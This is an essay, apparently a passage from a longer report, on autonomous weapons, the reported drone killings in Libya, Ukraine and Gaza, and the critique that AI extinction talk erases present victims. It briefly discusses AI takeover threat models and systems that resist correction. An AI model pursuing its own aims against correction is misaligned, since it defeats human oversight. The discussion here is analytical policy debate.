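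Armies also gave up little under the laser ban. They could keep lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident. Autonomy is worth much more to them than blinding lasers were. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and pilots, and a drone that needs no link can carry on to its target. And the argument for banning a weapon before it has victims no longer applies once it has some.

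### Dignity and data

With few injuries to point to, campaigners argued that the weapon was wrong in itself. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, anyone who kills in war must at least be able to recognise that the target is a human being, and to hold fire. The argument holds that software can't do this, so using it to kill wrongs even an enemy soldier whom a human would have been entitled to shoot. This argument does not depend on casualty figures, and it would still apply if the machine were more accurate.

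But older weapons, such as artillery shells, don't recognise anyone either, and the ICRC has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Supporters of the dignity argument can reply that a gunner chose where and when to fire. That is a fair answer for shells but not for mines, since nobody chooses who steps on one. So the argument supports extending the mine ban better than it proves that machines have introduced a new kind of wrong. It also gives mine survivors some standing in the debate, because they know what it is like to be injured by a device that cannot tell a farmer from a soldier.

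The coalition's term for the wrong is digital dehumanisation. In a statement at the UN in New York, Stop Killer Robots (2025) defined this as reducing people to data and then using the data to act in ways that harm them. Weapons that target people would be an extreme form of it. The coalition said they would also hit marginalised groups hardest, because the data behind them carry society's prejudices. The claim is plausible for a machine that picks out people by their faces, clothes or movements, but less obvious for one that targets fuel tanks.

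Stop Killer Robots' *Emerging tech and AI* connects autonomous weapons to the automated decisions that police, border guards and companies already make about people. This connection lets the campaign point to living people who can describe how automated decisions harmed them. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shop's security video. Williams has talked publicly about the arrest ever since. But a wrongful arrest is very different from a missile strike, and a diplomat could agree that face recognition is biased without agreeing to ban any weapon.

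The 2025 statement also listed supporters of a treaty, including Nobel laureates, faith leaders, tech workers and military veterans, but it did not list survivors.

### Witnesses to drones with pilots

People who had lived under drones were speaking in public when the campaign began. On 23 April 2013, the day the coalition launched in London, the young Yemeni writer Farea al-Muslimi told a US Senate subcommittee about an American strike on his home village six days earlier. That October Zubair Rehman, a 13-year-old from north-west Pakistan, came to Washington with his father and sister. A strike had injured him and killed his grandmother, Momina Bibi. "I no longer love blue skies", he said, because the drones did not fly when the sky was grey. *Living Under Drones* (2012), based on more than 130 interviews by researchers from the law schools of Stanford and New York University, had already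 reported that some Pakistanis avoided funerals and kept their children home from school.

In each of these strikes, a person decided to fire. The coalition said from the start that it was not trying to ban remotely piloted drones, so it could not present Rehman as a victim of the weapon it opposed. The closest link was the "signature strike", in which American officials approved attacks on unidentified men because their behaviour matched a pattern. This closely resembles what the coalition means by reducing people to data, except that officials did it rather than machines.

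Such testimony can also hurt the campaign. Stop Killer Robots wants human control over weapons, and humans controlled the missile that killed Momina Bibi. Someone who agrees with Arkin could take Rehman's story as a reason to try letting software decide. The coalition answers that control has to be meaningful, which means that the person deciding must have the time and information to judge the attack and be free to refuse.

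Gaza has become the main example of human control that is not meaningful. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong about one time in ten. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence.

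Even if the officers' accounts are right in every detail, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. It produced names, officers approved them, and aircrews dropped the bombs. Stop Killer Robots blurred this difference when it told the UN in 2025 about reports of weapons with "concerning levels of autonomy" in Gaza and Ukraine. The officers' accounts are good evidence that human approval can become a formality. They also reveal a gap in the coalition's plan, since a treaty that covered only autonomous weapons might not restrict a system like Lavender.

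### Libya, 2020

The first report of an autonomous attack on people came from a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya. In March 2021 the panel told the Security Council about fighting a year earlier, when forces loyal to the government in Tripoli drove back those of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. It wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, the weapons' users had programmed them to attack without a data link to an operator.

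*New Scientist* reported on this in May 2021, saying that drones may have attacked people autonomously for the first time. It was right to say "may", because the panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, and its "or" leaves open the possibility that piloted drones did all the damage. The panel also published no record of which mode a Kargu-2 was in when it struck. The head of STM, the manufacturer, said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. If the drone did kill someone on its own, nobody has identified the person.

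### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026 *New Scientist* published the next report, an interview in which Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said his own side had used such a weapon. He described a single test, two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, with orders to attack anything they found in a chosen area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that he said "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" at a Ukrainian embassy's press event.

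Nobody saw the autonomous drones kill anyone. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that operators later sent piloted drones to look at the area, found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. That is a reasonable guess, but the soldiers were at the front near Bakhmut and could have died in other ways. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, and the story might well impress buyers. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions.

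The claim that AI had killed soldiers on its own lost its qualifications as it spread. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) attributed the story to an arms producer, and its headline used a German verb form that marks hearsay. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) said the manufacturer had "confirmed" the deaths, but added "if true" a few lines later. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, called the test the first confirmed case of AI systems killing people in combat. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated.

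A humanitarian campaign would find it hard to speak for the dead men, even if the story is accurate. They were soldiers in an invading army, nobody has published their names, and their families have probably never heard that software may have killed them.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a wall beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded. Tetiana Bubynets, 19, died in hospital, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, also died of their injuries. bigmir)net's *Удар по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) records that by that evening the head of the regional administration had so far reported two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy among the wounded.

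Лютіков (2026) wrote about Bubynets the next day in *У неї було багато планів* ("She had many plans"), an article for the Ukrainian site OBOZ.UA. According to a tribute by her university, she was in the second year of a degree in accounting and taxation, had a job, and danced. The article mentions a Russian drone but not AI.

Seven weeks later, on 24 August, *The New York Times* reported that the drone had chosen its own target. Its reporters relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and others. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator to steer them. About six flew together that day, and none gave off a radio signal. The wrecks contained Jetson Orin modules, small computers made by Nvidia. The module in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so the experts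 could see the terrain images it used to stay on course and code showing what kinds of object it would attack.

The investigators believe that Russian operators sent the drone to that petrol station and left the software to find a target there, probably the propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and blew up before it reached the tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. CNN Brasil describes it as one of the first.

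This is much better evidence than exists for Libya or Bakhmut, but nearly all of it comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed the *Times* reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the one that killed three people does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the modules, but this does not establish what they were doing in the drones. Nvidia does not sell the modules in Russia, but resellers do, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). Each module costs a few hundred dollars, so other armies and armed groups could easily copy the design.

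If the investigators are right, the drone was an autonomous weapon and its victims were civilians. But it doesn't match the coalition's usual picture of a machine that selects a person to kill. The software was searching for tanks, and people chose to send the drone to a petrol station in a city. A pilot aiming at the same tanks might have killed as many people or more. So the deaths are a better argument for limiting where armies may use such weapons and what they may target than for the ban on weapons that target people. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer, draws a different lesson in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026): "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim". Criminal law usually requires intent, and it would be hard to show that anybody intended these three deaths.

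The victims' families have so far had little part in the story, and the articles by OBOZ.UA, The Insider, Meduza and CNN Brasil quote none of them. The other people wounded at the petrol station could tell diplomats what happened to them, if asked and willing. The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026, four months after the deaths.

### Who or what chose the target?

Unlike Rutherford and Habib, those survivors would have trouble knowing what kind of weapon had injured them. Someone who steps on a mine knows that it was a mine, and a surgeon can usually confirm it from the wound. A drone's victim may know that it was a drone, and perhaps whose, but nobody on the ground can see whether a pilot or a program picked the target, because that depends on what happened inside a computer in the last seconds of the flight. Robert Williams learned that software had picked him out only because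 a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong.

On 9 July, three days after the deaths of Bubynets and the others, a drone hit another petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing one person and injuring three. УНН's *Армія рф атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* called it a Russian drone and gave no details of how it found its target. It could have been another of the experimental drones that Ukraine says Russia has been testing on the city since May, or it could equally have had a pilot. The three people it injured can describe the explosion, but they can't say whether the drone had a pilot.

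Investigators can sometimes find out who chose the target, starting with the wreckage. Wreckage shows what a weapon could do, but not always what it did. A Kargu-2 might be able to fly with or without an operator, so finding one in the Libyan desert would not settle who chose the target. A missing antenna is stronger evidence that a drone had no operator, but investigators still have to rule out the cable-guided drones that both armies in Ukraine fly, which give off no radio signal but carry a spool of optical fibre.

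The data on board can reveal more. The stored pictures of terrain from Zaporizhzhia show only that the drone could find its own way, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The code that lists kinds of target is better evidence that it could choose what to hit. The best evidence would be a log of what the camera detected and what the software did in response. Much of this data will often be missing, because an explosion can destroy the computer, and a drone flying without a radio link to a pilot can't send a copy home. Castellanos-Jankiewicz warns that nobody may be able to verify afterwards what such a drone detected or targeted. Russia will presumably encrypt the next version, now that it has read that its enemies were studying the code.

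Admissions can fill some of the gaps. The claim about Bakhmut rests almost entirely on one admission, and most of what outsiders know about Lavender also comes from admissions. But Kokhanovskyy had something to sell, and the Israeli officers described a system rather than particular strikes. A Palestinian whose family died in a bombing in 2023 still can't find out whether Lavender produced the name that officers approved.

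How well an attack is documented also depends on where the wreckage lands. A drone that kills civilians usually comes down on their side of the front, so their own authorities can examine it. Ukraine has drone specialists, forensic laboratories and foreign reporters, and an interest in publishing whatever makes Russia look bad. Most countries at war have far fewer resources for investigating attacks. If the same drone hit a market in Sudan, the victims' families might learn only that it was a drone. The first well-documented victims of autonomous weapons will therefore tend to come from places with the means to document them, and may not be the first victims.

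A treaty could fix some of this. Matthew Rosenquist, a security consultant, accepts that armies will use autonomous weapons, but in Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) he asks for an agreement that gives somebody authority to investigate incidents. Investigators would need more evidence than the wreckage of a drone. The army that launched the drone knows which software it loaded, what targets it set and where it allowed the drone to operate, and a treaty could require the army to keep those records and hand them over. Governments could also put the burden of proof on the attacker, who would have to show that a person had chosen the target. Armies would resist both ideas, since an enemy who saw the records would learn how their weapons work.

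The cluster munitions treaty bars states from favouring that weapon's victims over people injured in other ways. If a treaty on autonomous weapons borrowed this rule, injured people could get help without having to prove that the drone that hurt them was acting autonomously.

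## Why do critics say that talk of human extinction erases people already being targeted?

Fifteen days after *The New York Times* reported that a Russian drone had picked its own target in Zaporizhzhia, Jacob Coxon posted the warning that AI could kill everyone. Some critics thought the public was worrying about the wrong deaths. Their complaint, the erasure charge, combines five arguments. They say that the word "humanity" hides who is most exposed to violence, and that some peoples have already lived through the catastrophe others fear. They also say that talk of extinction takes attention and money from present harm, gives technologists an authority that injured people should have, and blames a future machine for what states and companies are doing now.

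Most of these arguments predate the drone in Zaporizhzhia. Several were made about AI in general, or about the end of the world from any cause, so they need some adapting before they apply to weapons. Someone could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

### The charge in 2026

In *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, published by the American socialist magazine *Jacobin* on 20 September 2026, the interviewer Nick French described a panic about AI, with industry whistleblowers and politicians such as Bernie Sanders warning of an apocalypse. French reminded readers that AI was already killing people, citing the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia and the Israeli army's use of AI to select targets in Gaza.

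French was interviewing Robert Sparrow of Monash University, a philosopher who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Sparrow has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, but he was more cautious about the drone than the magazine's headline was. "There's not an enormous amount of choice going on there", he said. People had decided to attack gas cylinders, picked the petrol station and fired the drone towards it. Israel's Harpy, which circles until it detects an active air defence radar and then crashes into it, has long had a similar ability. For Sparrow, the news was that Russia had used such a drone, that its chip was easy to buy, and that it had killed civilians. He still expects armies to hand more and more decisions to machines unless people band together to stop them.

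Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, was more certain, describing the drones as completely beyond their operators' control and arguing that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. This disagreement matters more to the remedy than to the charge of erasure. Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii are dead either way, and a warning about superintelligence doesn't mention them. But if Sparrow is right that people chose the target, a narrow ban on autonomous weapons might not cover the drone that killed all three.

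In August a military surgeon, Darren Mann, had made a friendlier version of the complaint in a letter to the *Guardian*. He was answering an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had warned that an AI arms race was putting humanity at risk. According to AInauten's *Autonomous drones and the future of war in an AI-driven world*, Mann began by agreeing with Russell that the people who build AI fear losing control of it. Mann added that the problem is already "loaded into weapons, where a loss of control kills a civilian today". AInauten, a site that collects AI news, objected that a reader's letter offers no verifiable evidence that such weapons are in use. The *Times* article on Zaporizhzhia provided some evidence of their use that month.

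Mann and Russell probably mean different things by loss of control, though. Researchers who fear extinction usually mean that a system pursues its own aims and resists correction, while Mann means that a weapon hits someone nobody chose to hit. The failure in Zaporizhzhia was closer to bad steering than to a system resisting correction, and a drone that steered better would have reached the propane tanks.

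Even so, the shared phrase has given the two groups a common subject. *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control* (Overton, 2026) discusses AI that people can no longer understand, and treats it as a problem of civilian protection and accountability. The article appeared on the website of Action on Armed Violence, a British charity that records the victims of explosive weapons. Russell has also campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, so a person can worry about human extinction and still work to prevent particular deaths.

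### Who is included in "humanity"?

In a 2017 article on drones, Lauren Wilcox, who studies gender and war, examined how a person becomes a target. *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Acheson, 2025) quotes the article and explains that software found the patterns behind America's signature strikes in video, phone data, emails and social media posts. Wilcox called these bundles of data "icons for killable bodies". What looks suspicious depends on who is watching and where. Men with rifles in the back of a pickup truck look like hunters in Texas and like militants in Waziristan.

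Wilcox's later chapter *No Humans in the Loop* discusses killer robots and race. Campaigners want a human to approve each attack, as a human did before the strike that killed Momina Bibi. But European empires spent centuries treating colonised and enslaved people as less than fully human, and a person who has learned to see someone as a threat may do very little to protect them.

Sex, like race, makes some people more exposed. Acheson, who works for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), argues that treating every man of a certain age as a fighter is a form of gender-based violence, because it substitutes his sex for evidence. The officers who checked Lavender's choices in Gaza mainly confirmed that the target was male. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025), Acheson told a UN meeting that human oversight has its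 own bias, because people tend to assume that the technology is right.

In the case of extinction, critics argue that AI-enabled violence falls mainly on certain people, and that warnings about "humanity" hide them by describing everyone as equally at risk. But someone can warn that AI could kill everyone and still accept that some people face much more danger from other uses of AI. Extinction would also kill the people whom armies already target. They have more years of life to lose, since poorer countries tend to have younger populations. The median age is about 15 in Niger and 49 in Japan.

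But only complete extinction would affect everyone equally. When the *Titanic* sank, about six in ten first-class passengers survived, compared with a quarter of those in third class. A war between AI-directed armies that killed a tenth of the world's population would kill a larger share of some countries' populations than of others'. Disasters that some people survive are presumably more likely than extinction, so "everyone" is a poor description of the likely victims.

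Talking about humanity can also lead to the wrong rule. A treaty that put a human in charge of every weapon might satisfy somebody who fears a machine takeover, but it would leave the people of Waziristan in the same danger as before. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a chapter published by Oxford University Press, takes up this problem by examining "meaningful human control" from liberal, critical race and post-modern feminist positions. Stop Killer Robots tries to avoid the problem by demanding rules that protect everybody while arguing that weapons are tools of colonial and imperial power that do disproportionate harm to minorities.

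The claim about who suffers also fits the facts less well than it once did. Acheson wrote in a submission that countries of the Global South do not develop or use AI weapons but have become the place where others test them. Pakistan, Yemen and Gaza fit that description. But the same submission describes a partnership between the American company Anduril and India's Mahindra Group to build AI-enabled drones, and Jacobin illustrated its interview with a photograph of the Colombian army activating its first drone battalion. The people reported killed near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia were Russians and Ukrainians.

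### Peoples whose worlds have already ended

In *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'*, Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury (2020) wrote about apocalyptic thinking in general, not AI weapons. They argued that people who imagine the end of the world usually have in mind the end of one comfortable, mostly white world. Colonisers had already destroyed the worlds of many Indigenous and Black peoples by killing them, taking their land and suppressing their languages. People who describe catastrophe as something still to come overlook this history, and sometimes cast the descendants of those peoples as part of the threat.

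*The End of the World, for Whom?*, an essay about climate change, describes how this feels to people who grew up in such communities. It says that fear of a coming apocalypse "only reminds those with broken worlds of how forgotten they are". The essay also blames a few white men from a few nations for nearly all the decisions that led to the present danger. Nearly the same complaint could be made about AI models.

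People who warn about AI sometimes cite past conquests as evidence about their own future. In a 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque to argue that an AI could take over without an overwhelming advantage. This is a reasonable use of history, but it also turns what happened to the Aztecs and the Incas into a lesson for everyone else, even though their descendants are alive and could be asked for their views.

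The obvious reply is that extinction leaves no descendants. The Herero of Namibia survived a German campaign of extermination between 1904 and 1908, and their leaders have since demanded reparations in an American court. After extinction, nobody could bring a case, rebuild a language or have children. So someone can consistently believe that some peoples have already suffered an apocalypse and that the death of everyone would be a further and greater loss, including to those peoples.

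Fear of the end of the world is not limited to comfortable people. *Apocalypse from Below* places Mitchell and Chaudhury among the green thinkers who suspect that apocalyptic thinking leads to authoritarian and discriminatory policies, but notes that other political theorists have begun to defend it. Oppressed people have often found hope in the idea of the world ending, because the existing world oppressed them. In 1890 many Native Americans took up the Ghost Dance, which promised that the settlers' world would pass away and the dead would return. American officials saw the dance as a threat, and that December soldiers killed more than 150 Lakota at Wounded Knee.

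That massacre also illustrates why critics are suspicious of emergency politics. A government that believes it faces total destruction can justify extreme measures, and it tends to use them against people it already distrusts. The risk with AI is that a government treats the technology as a matter of national survival and builds the weapons first.

### Attention and money

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, is mainly concerned with AI in general rather than its use in war. In a 2018 study with Timnit Gebru, she tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst was wrong about roughly 35% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Her book *Unmasking AI* (2023) is about people she calls "excoded", whom automated systems misidentify, reject or put under suspicion. She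 argues that ranking hypothetical dangers above these harms diverts money and lawmakers' time from them. If companies truly fear that their products might end humanity, she adds, they could stop releasing them.

Buolamwini says governments worried about lethal AI can adopt the weapons ban that Stop Killer Robots wants. They can do so without believing that machines will destroy humankind.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this argument from articles and interviews and tested it. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harm because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The conclusion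 follows if these premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Swoboda and colleagues found most of the argument's links weak and concluded that it lacks empirical support. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT would explain both the investment and the fear of extinction. Companies still react to present embarrassments, as Google did when it took an image generator offline for producing inaccurate and biased pictures. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Swoboda and colleagues accepted that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a person worried about bias would spend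 money on cleaning up training data, which a person worried about extinction might consider useless.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, though that doesn't make the paper's reasoning wrong. A bigger limit is that its evidence concerns deepfakes, fraud, biased images and lost jobs rather than military targeting, over which California's governor has no authority. The paper also found no evidence of distraction, but that doesn't show there is none. Testing the distraction hypothesis would require experiments and spending records.

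They object that Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence in her book without separating them. The distinction matters in the debate over weapons because work on these harms is funded from different sources. A foundation that pays for research on superintelligence might otherwise have paid for research on face recognition, but it would probably not have bought prostheses in Cambodia. The cuts that now keep mine survivors away from conferences were made to humanitarian budgets, and fear of AI had no obvious part in them.

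Some critics go further and object to discussing future harm at all while present harm continues. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch asked in 2023 for a focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and loss of privacy. But Human Rights Watch began arguing against autonomous weapons in 2012, before the weapons had any known victims, and waiting for a known problem would have delayed its campaign by more than a decade.

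### Whose predictions count?

In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Singh and Vale object that institutions in rich countries mostly decide what gets studied. They wrote the essay for the AI Now Institute's lexicon, a series offering alternatives to the usual ways of talking about AI. It covers AI in general and takes weapons as its first example. Research funding is limited, and these institutions have chosen questions such as when superintelligence will arrive and how to give it human values. Some dangers attract this interest because they are "sexy", a word Singh and Vale borrow from another scholar. Unlike electronic waste in Ghana, these dangers are easy to picture, arrive suddenly, belong to one academic field and flatter human inventiveness.

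Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), writing about AI in general, argue in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* that what people regard as the worst case depends partly on their culture, including what they understand by intelligence. In their view, a more realistic worst case is a world with no agreed rules on AI, where poorer countries depend on how a few powers choose to interpret their rights and needs. They call this hermeneutical injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for what happens when a group has so little part in shaping shared ideas that others cannot properly understand its experience.

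The relativism goes too far if it includes extinction. Cultures disagree about intelligence and progress, but almost all would consider the death of everyone the worst outcome. They can still reasonably disagree about how likely extinction is and what to do first, and research funders make those judgements.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside technology executives. They add that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy dominated policy debates long before AI, usually by playing dangers down. These points answer the complaint that executives have too much influence better than the complaint that harmed people have too little, since replacing executives with professors would still leave out people who have lived under drones.

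A better defence is that there are no survivors of human extinction to invite. When a danger hasn't happened yet, people who can predict it are treated as the authorities, as the roboticists and lawyers who warned about autonomous weapons were in 2012. But predicting what armies will do with AI takes more than computer science. Farea al-Muslimi, who told US senators about a drone strike on his village, knew things about how a powerful state chooses its targets that a machine learning researcher would have no reason to know. People like him could help judge which forecasts are realistic, even forecasts of harms they have not suffered.

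### States, companies and the machine

Acheson's April 2025 submission to the UN for WILPF, which has opposed war since 1915, doesn't discuss extinction, so the argument about blame comes from comparing it with the warnings that do. Acheson describes people and institutions making choices. Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company received about $28 billion from military budgets between 2018 and 2022, and venture capital firms put nearly $100 billion into military technology start-ups from 2021 to 2023. Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Anduril began with surveillance systems for borders and bases and now makes attack drones. Acheson also quotes the writer Dan McQuillan, who considers AI weapons dangerous "not because AI is all-powerful" but because AI works badly and its users don't much mind the extra deaths.

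On this view, stories about a machine that escapes its makers relieve people of responsibility. Singh and Vale agree that such stories present AI as developing outside human control, when the pursuit of profit is driving it. In response, WILPF calls for a ban on all military use of AI, and asks engineers not to build military AI and pension funds not to invest in it.

Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) makes the same complaint about the fear of killer robots. It argues that while the public worried about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, companies were selling armies software that makes many of a soldier's judgments, and armies kept just enough human control on paper to deflect responsibility. If that is right, the name Stop Killer Robots also helps distract the public from this software.

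People who fear extinction can reply that they blame companies too. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely argued that as AI systems become more valuable, it will get harder to restrain the firms that own them, which are already "plenty good" at carrying on with risky things. Coxon, who resigned from one of those firms, doesn't blame AI alone either. Acheson uses some of the language that critics of extinction talk dislike, warning that machine learning could "supersede any form of human control" and calling for a ban in the name of "human and planetary well-being".

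Still, blame for something that hasn't happened yet is hard to act on. No court can try a company for a future extinction, but a prosecutor could in principle name whoever sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz warns that international law governs human decisions and fits this kind of killing badly. Critics who say AI is already killing people on its own are therefore open to their own objection, because a commander accused of the attack could blame the machine. In Sparrow's less dramatic account, people picked the petrol station, so they remain to blame.

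### Ranking dangers by the number of people at stake

Suppose an official treats every life as equal and ranks dangers by multiplying the number of people who might die by the chance that they will. A one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year, more than the 6,929 people killed or injured by landmines and other explosive remnants in 2025. Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years, which comes to over 800 million expected deaths. The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia would count for almost nothing in this ranking.

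Counting people not yet born makes the gap far wider. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a conservative estimate of ten thousand trillion possible future lives. By that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a hundred million people. Singh and Vale object that Bostrom measures the loss by technological progress and colonised planets, which they see as a lost chance to keep accumulating capital. That is a fair objection to Bostrom's picture of a good future, but it doesn't apply to the official, who counted only people alive today and reached the same order of priorities.

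The erasure charge is hardest to answer here, because present victims can end up last even if nobody is prejudiced or dishonest. Extinction would kill them too, but in the official's calculation each of them is one eight-billionth of the total, and it makes no difference that somebody is already shooting at them.

There are good reasons not to base decisions on such a calculation alone. No one knows whether the yearly chance of extinction is one in ten or one in ten million, and the ranking depends on the answer, whereas a team that clears a field in Laos can be fairly sure of preventing injuries. A budget also has to consider how much good the next dollar would do, which may be a lot for a small problem that people know how to solve.

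Another argument is that some duties don't depend on how many people are at risk. A government that is wrongly bombing people has to stop, even if its diplomats are working on a threat that could kill more. Governments banned mines in 1997 because armies were laying them and could stop, although malaria killed many times more people that year. Humanitarian disarmament would never have started if it had been required to address the world's biggest killer first.

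### Small harms that add up

Singh and Vale suggest that present harms could grow into extinction, though the argument so far has treated the two as competing concerns. Drawing on work by Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues, they point out that the size of a disaster depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are as well as on the hazard. A shock that a rich country absorbs can destroy a poor one, and a series of smaller shocks can cause the kind of catastrophe people expect from an asteroid.

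The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh developed this argument more fully in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In a decisive catastrophe, something like a superintelligence takes over suddenly. In an accumulative one, AI causes many lesser harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, lost trust and economic disruption, which weaken the institutions that societies need to recover. Eventually a shock they could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. If this is possible, even someone who cares only about existential risk has a reason to care about what AI is doing now.

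A military version is easy to imagine, and it doesn't require superintelligence. Each army that lets software choose targets gives its rivals a reason to do the same, and less time to think. Commanders get used to approving a target in 20 seconds. Investigators can't establish who or what killed the victims, so nobody is held responsible. Then two nuclear powers enter the runaway escalation that the ICRC warns about. But wars have killed and impoverished people for centuries without ending civilisation, and most of the harm AI does will probably neither get worse nor lead to anything larger.

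Singh and Vale go further than Kasirzadeh, claiming that present risks in the Global South already equal the predicted ones in size and moral significance. Their examples vary widely in strength. Many of the autonomous weapons they describe were American and Israeli drones with pilots. They also include chatbots that were replacing call centre workers in the Philippines, but losing these jobs can ruin a family without wiping out a country. They cite Bostrom's own category of "flawed realization", in which humanity becomes technologically advanced but in a dismal way, and argue that progress that brings ecological collapse and mass misery should count. It could, but Bostrom's category also requires that the damage be irreversible. Swoboda and colleagues use "existential" to mean extinction only, so the two papers can agree on the facts about present harm and still disagree about whether it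 is existential.

The accumulative view has a drawback for the people it is supposed to help, because it treats their injuries as important for what they might lead to. If a forecaster showed that the injuries would lead to nothing further, the reason for helping would disappear. Habib, who lost his legs to a bomblet, did not have to show that his injury would lead to anything else.

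## What do governments and campaigners in the Global South say themselves?

Critics often make the erasure charge on behalf of the Global South, but governments there have also made their own case. Between February 2023 and April 2024, countries in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa issued three joint statements calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons. None of the three mentions human extinction or includes any complaint about people who talk about it.

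### Belén, Port of Spain and Freetown

Costa Rica hosted the first meeting, in Belén, where delegates from 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries agreed on the Belén Communiqué. According to The Costa Rica News, they were worried about international peace and the role of people in war. They wanted humans to keep meaningful control so that war would not become more dehumanised and individuals and states would still answer for their actions. Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch add in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* that the delegates invoked the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war that appeals to humanity and the public conscience where no specific rule exists.

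A European government could have given all these reasons, and three did a month later, when Spain, Portugal and Andorra joined other Ibero-American countries in repeating much of the Belén text at the Ibero-American Summit in Santo Domingo. The summit's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023) calls for stronger law to prevent the death, injury and displacement of civilians, and mentions the human rights of victims.

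The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a group of 15 mostly small states, met in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, that September. Its members had more local worries. In *Caribbean Moving Against “Killer Robots”*, Richards (2023) connected the meeting with a rise in murders in Jamaica, the Bahamas and Trinidad and Tobago. Ronald Sanders, an ambassador for Antigua and Barbuda, told the delegates that autonomous weapons were already a danger to the region and urged governments to consider banning them now. In the CARICOM Declaration, members ask for a treaty that covers policing, borders and the risk of these weapons reaching criminals and terrorists. CARICOM presented this as the region's own contribution to a debate that had mostly been about war.

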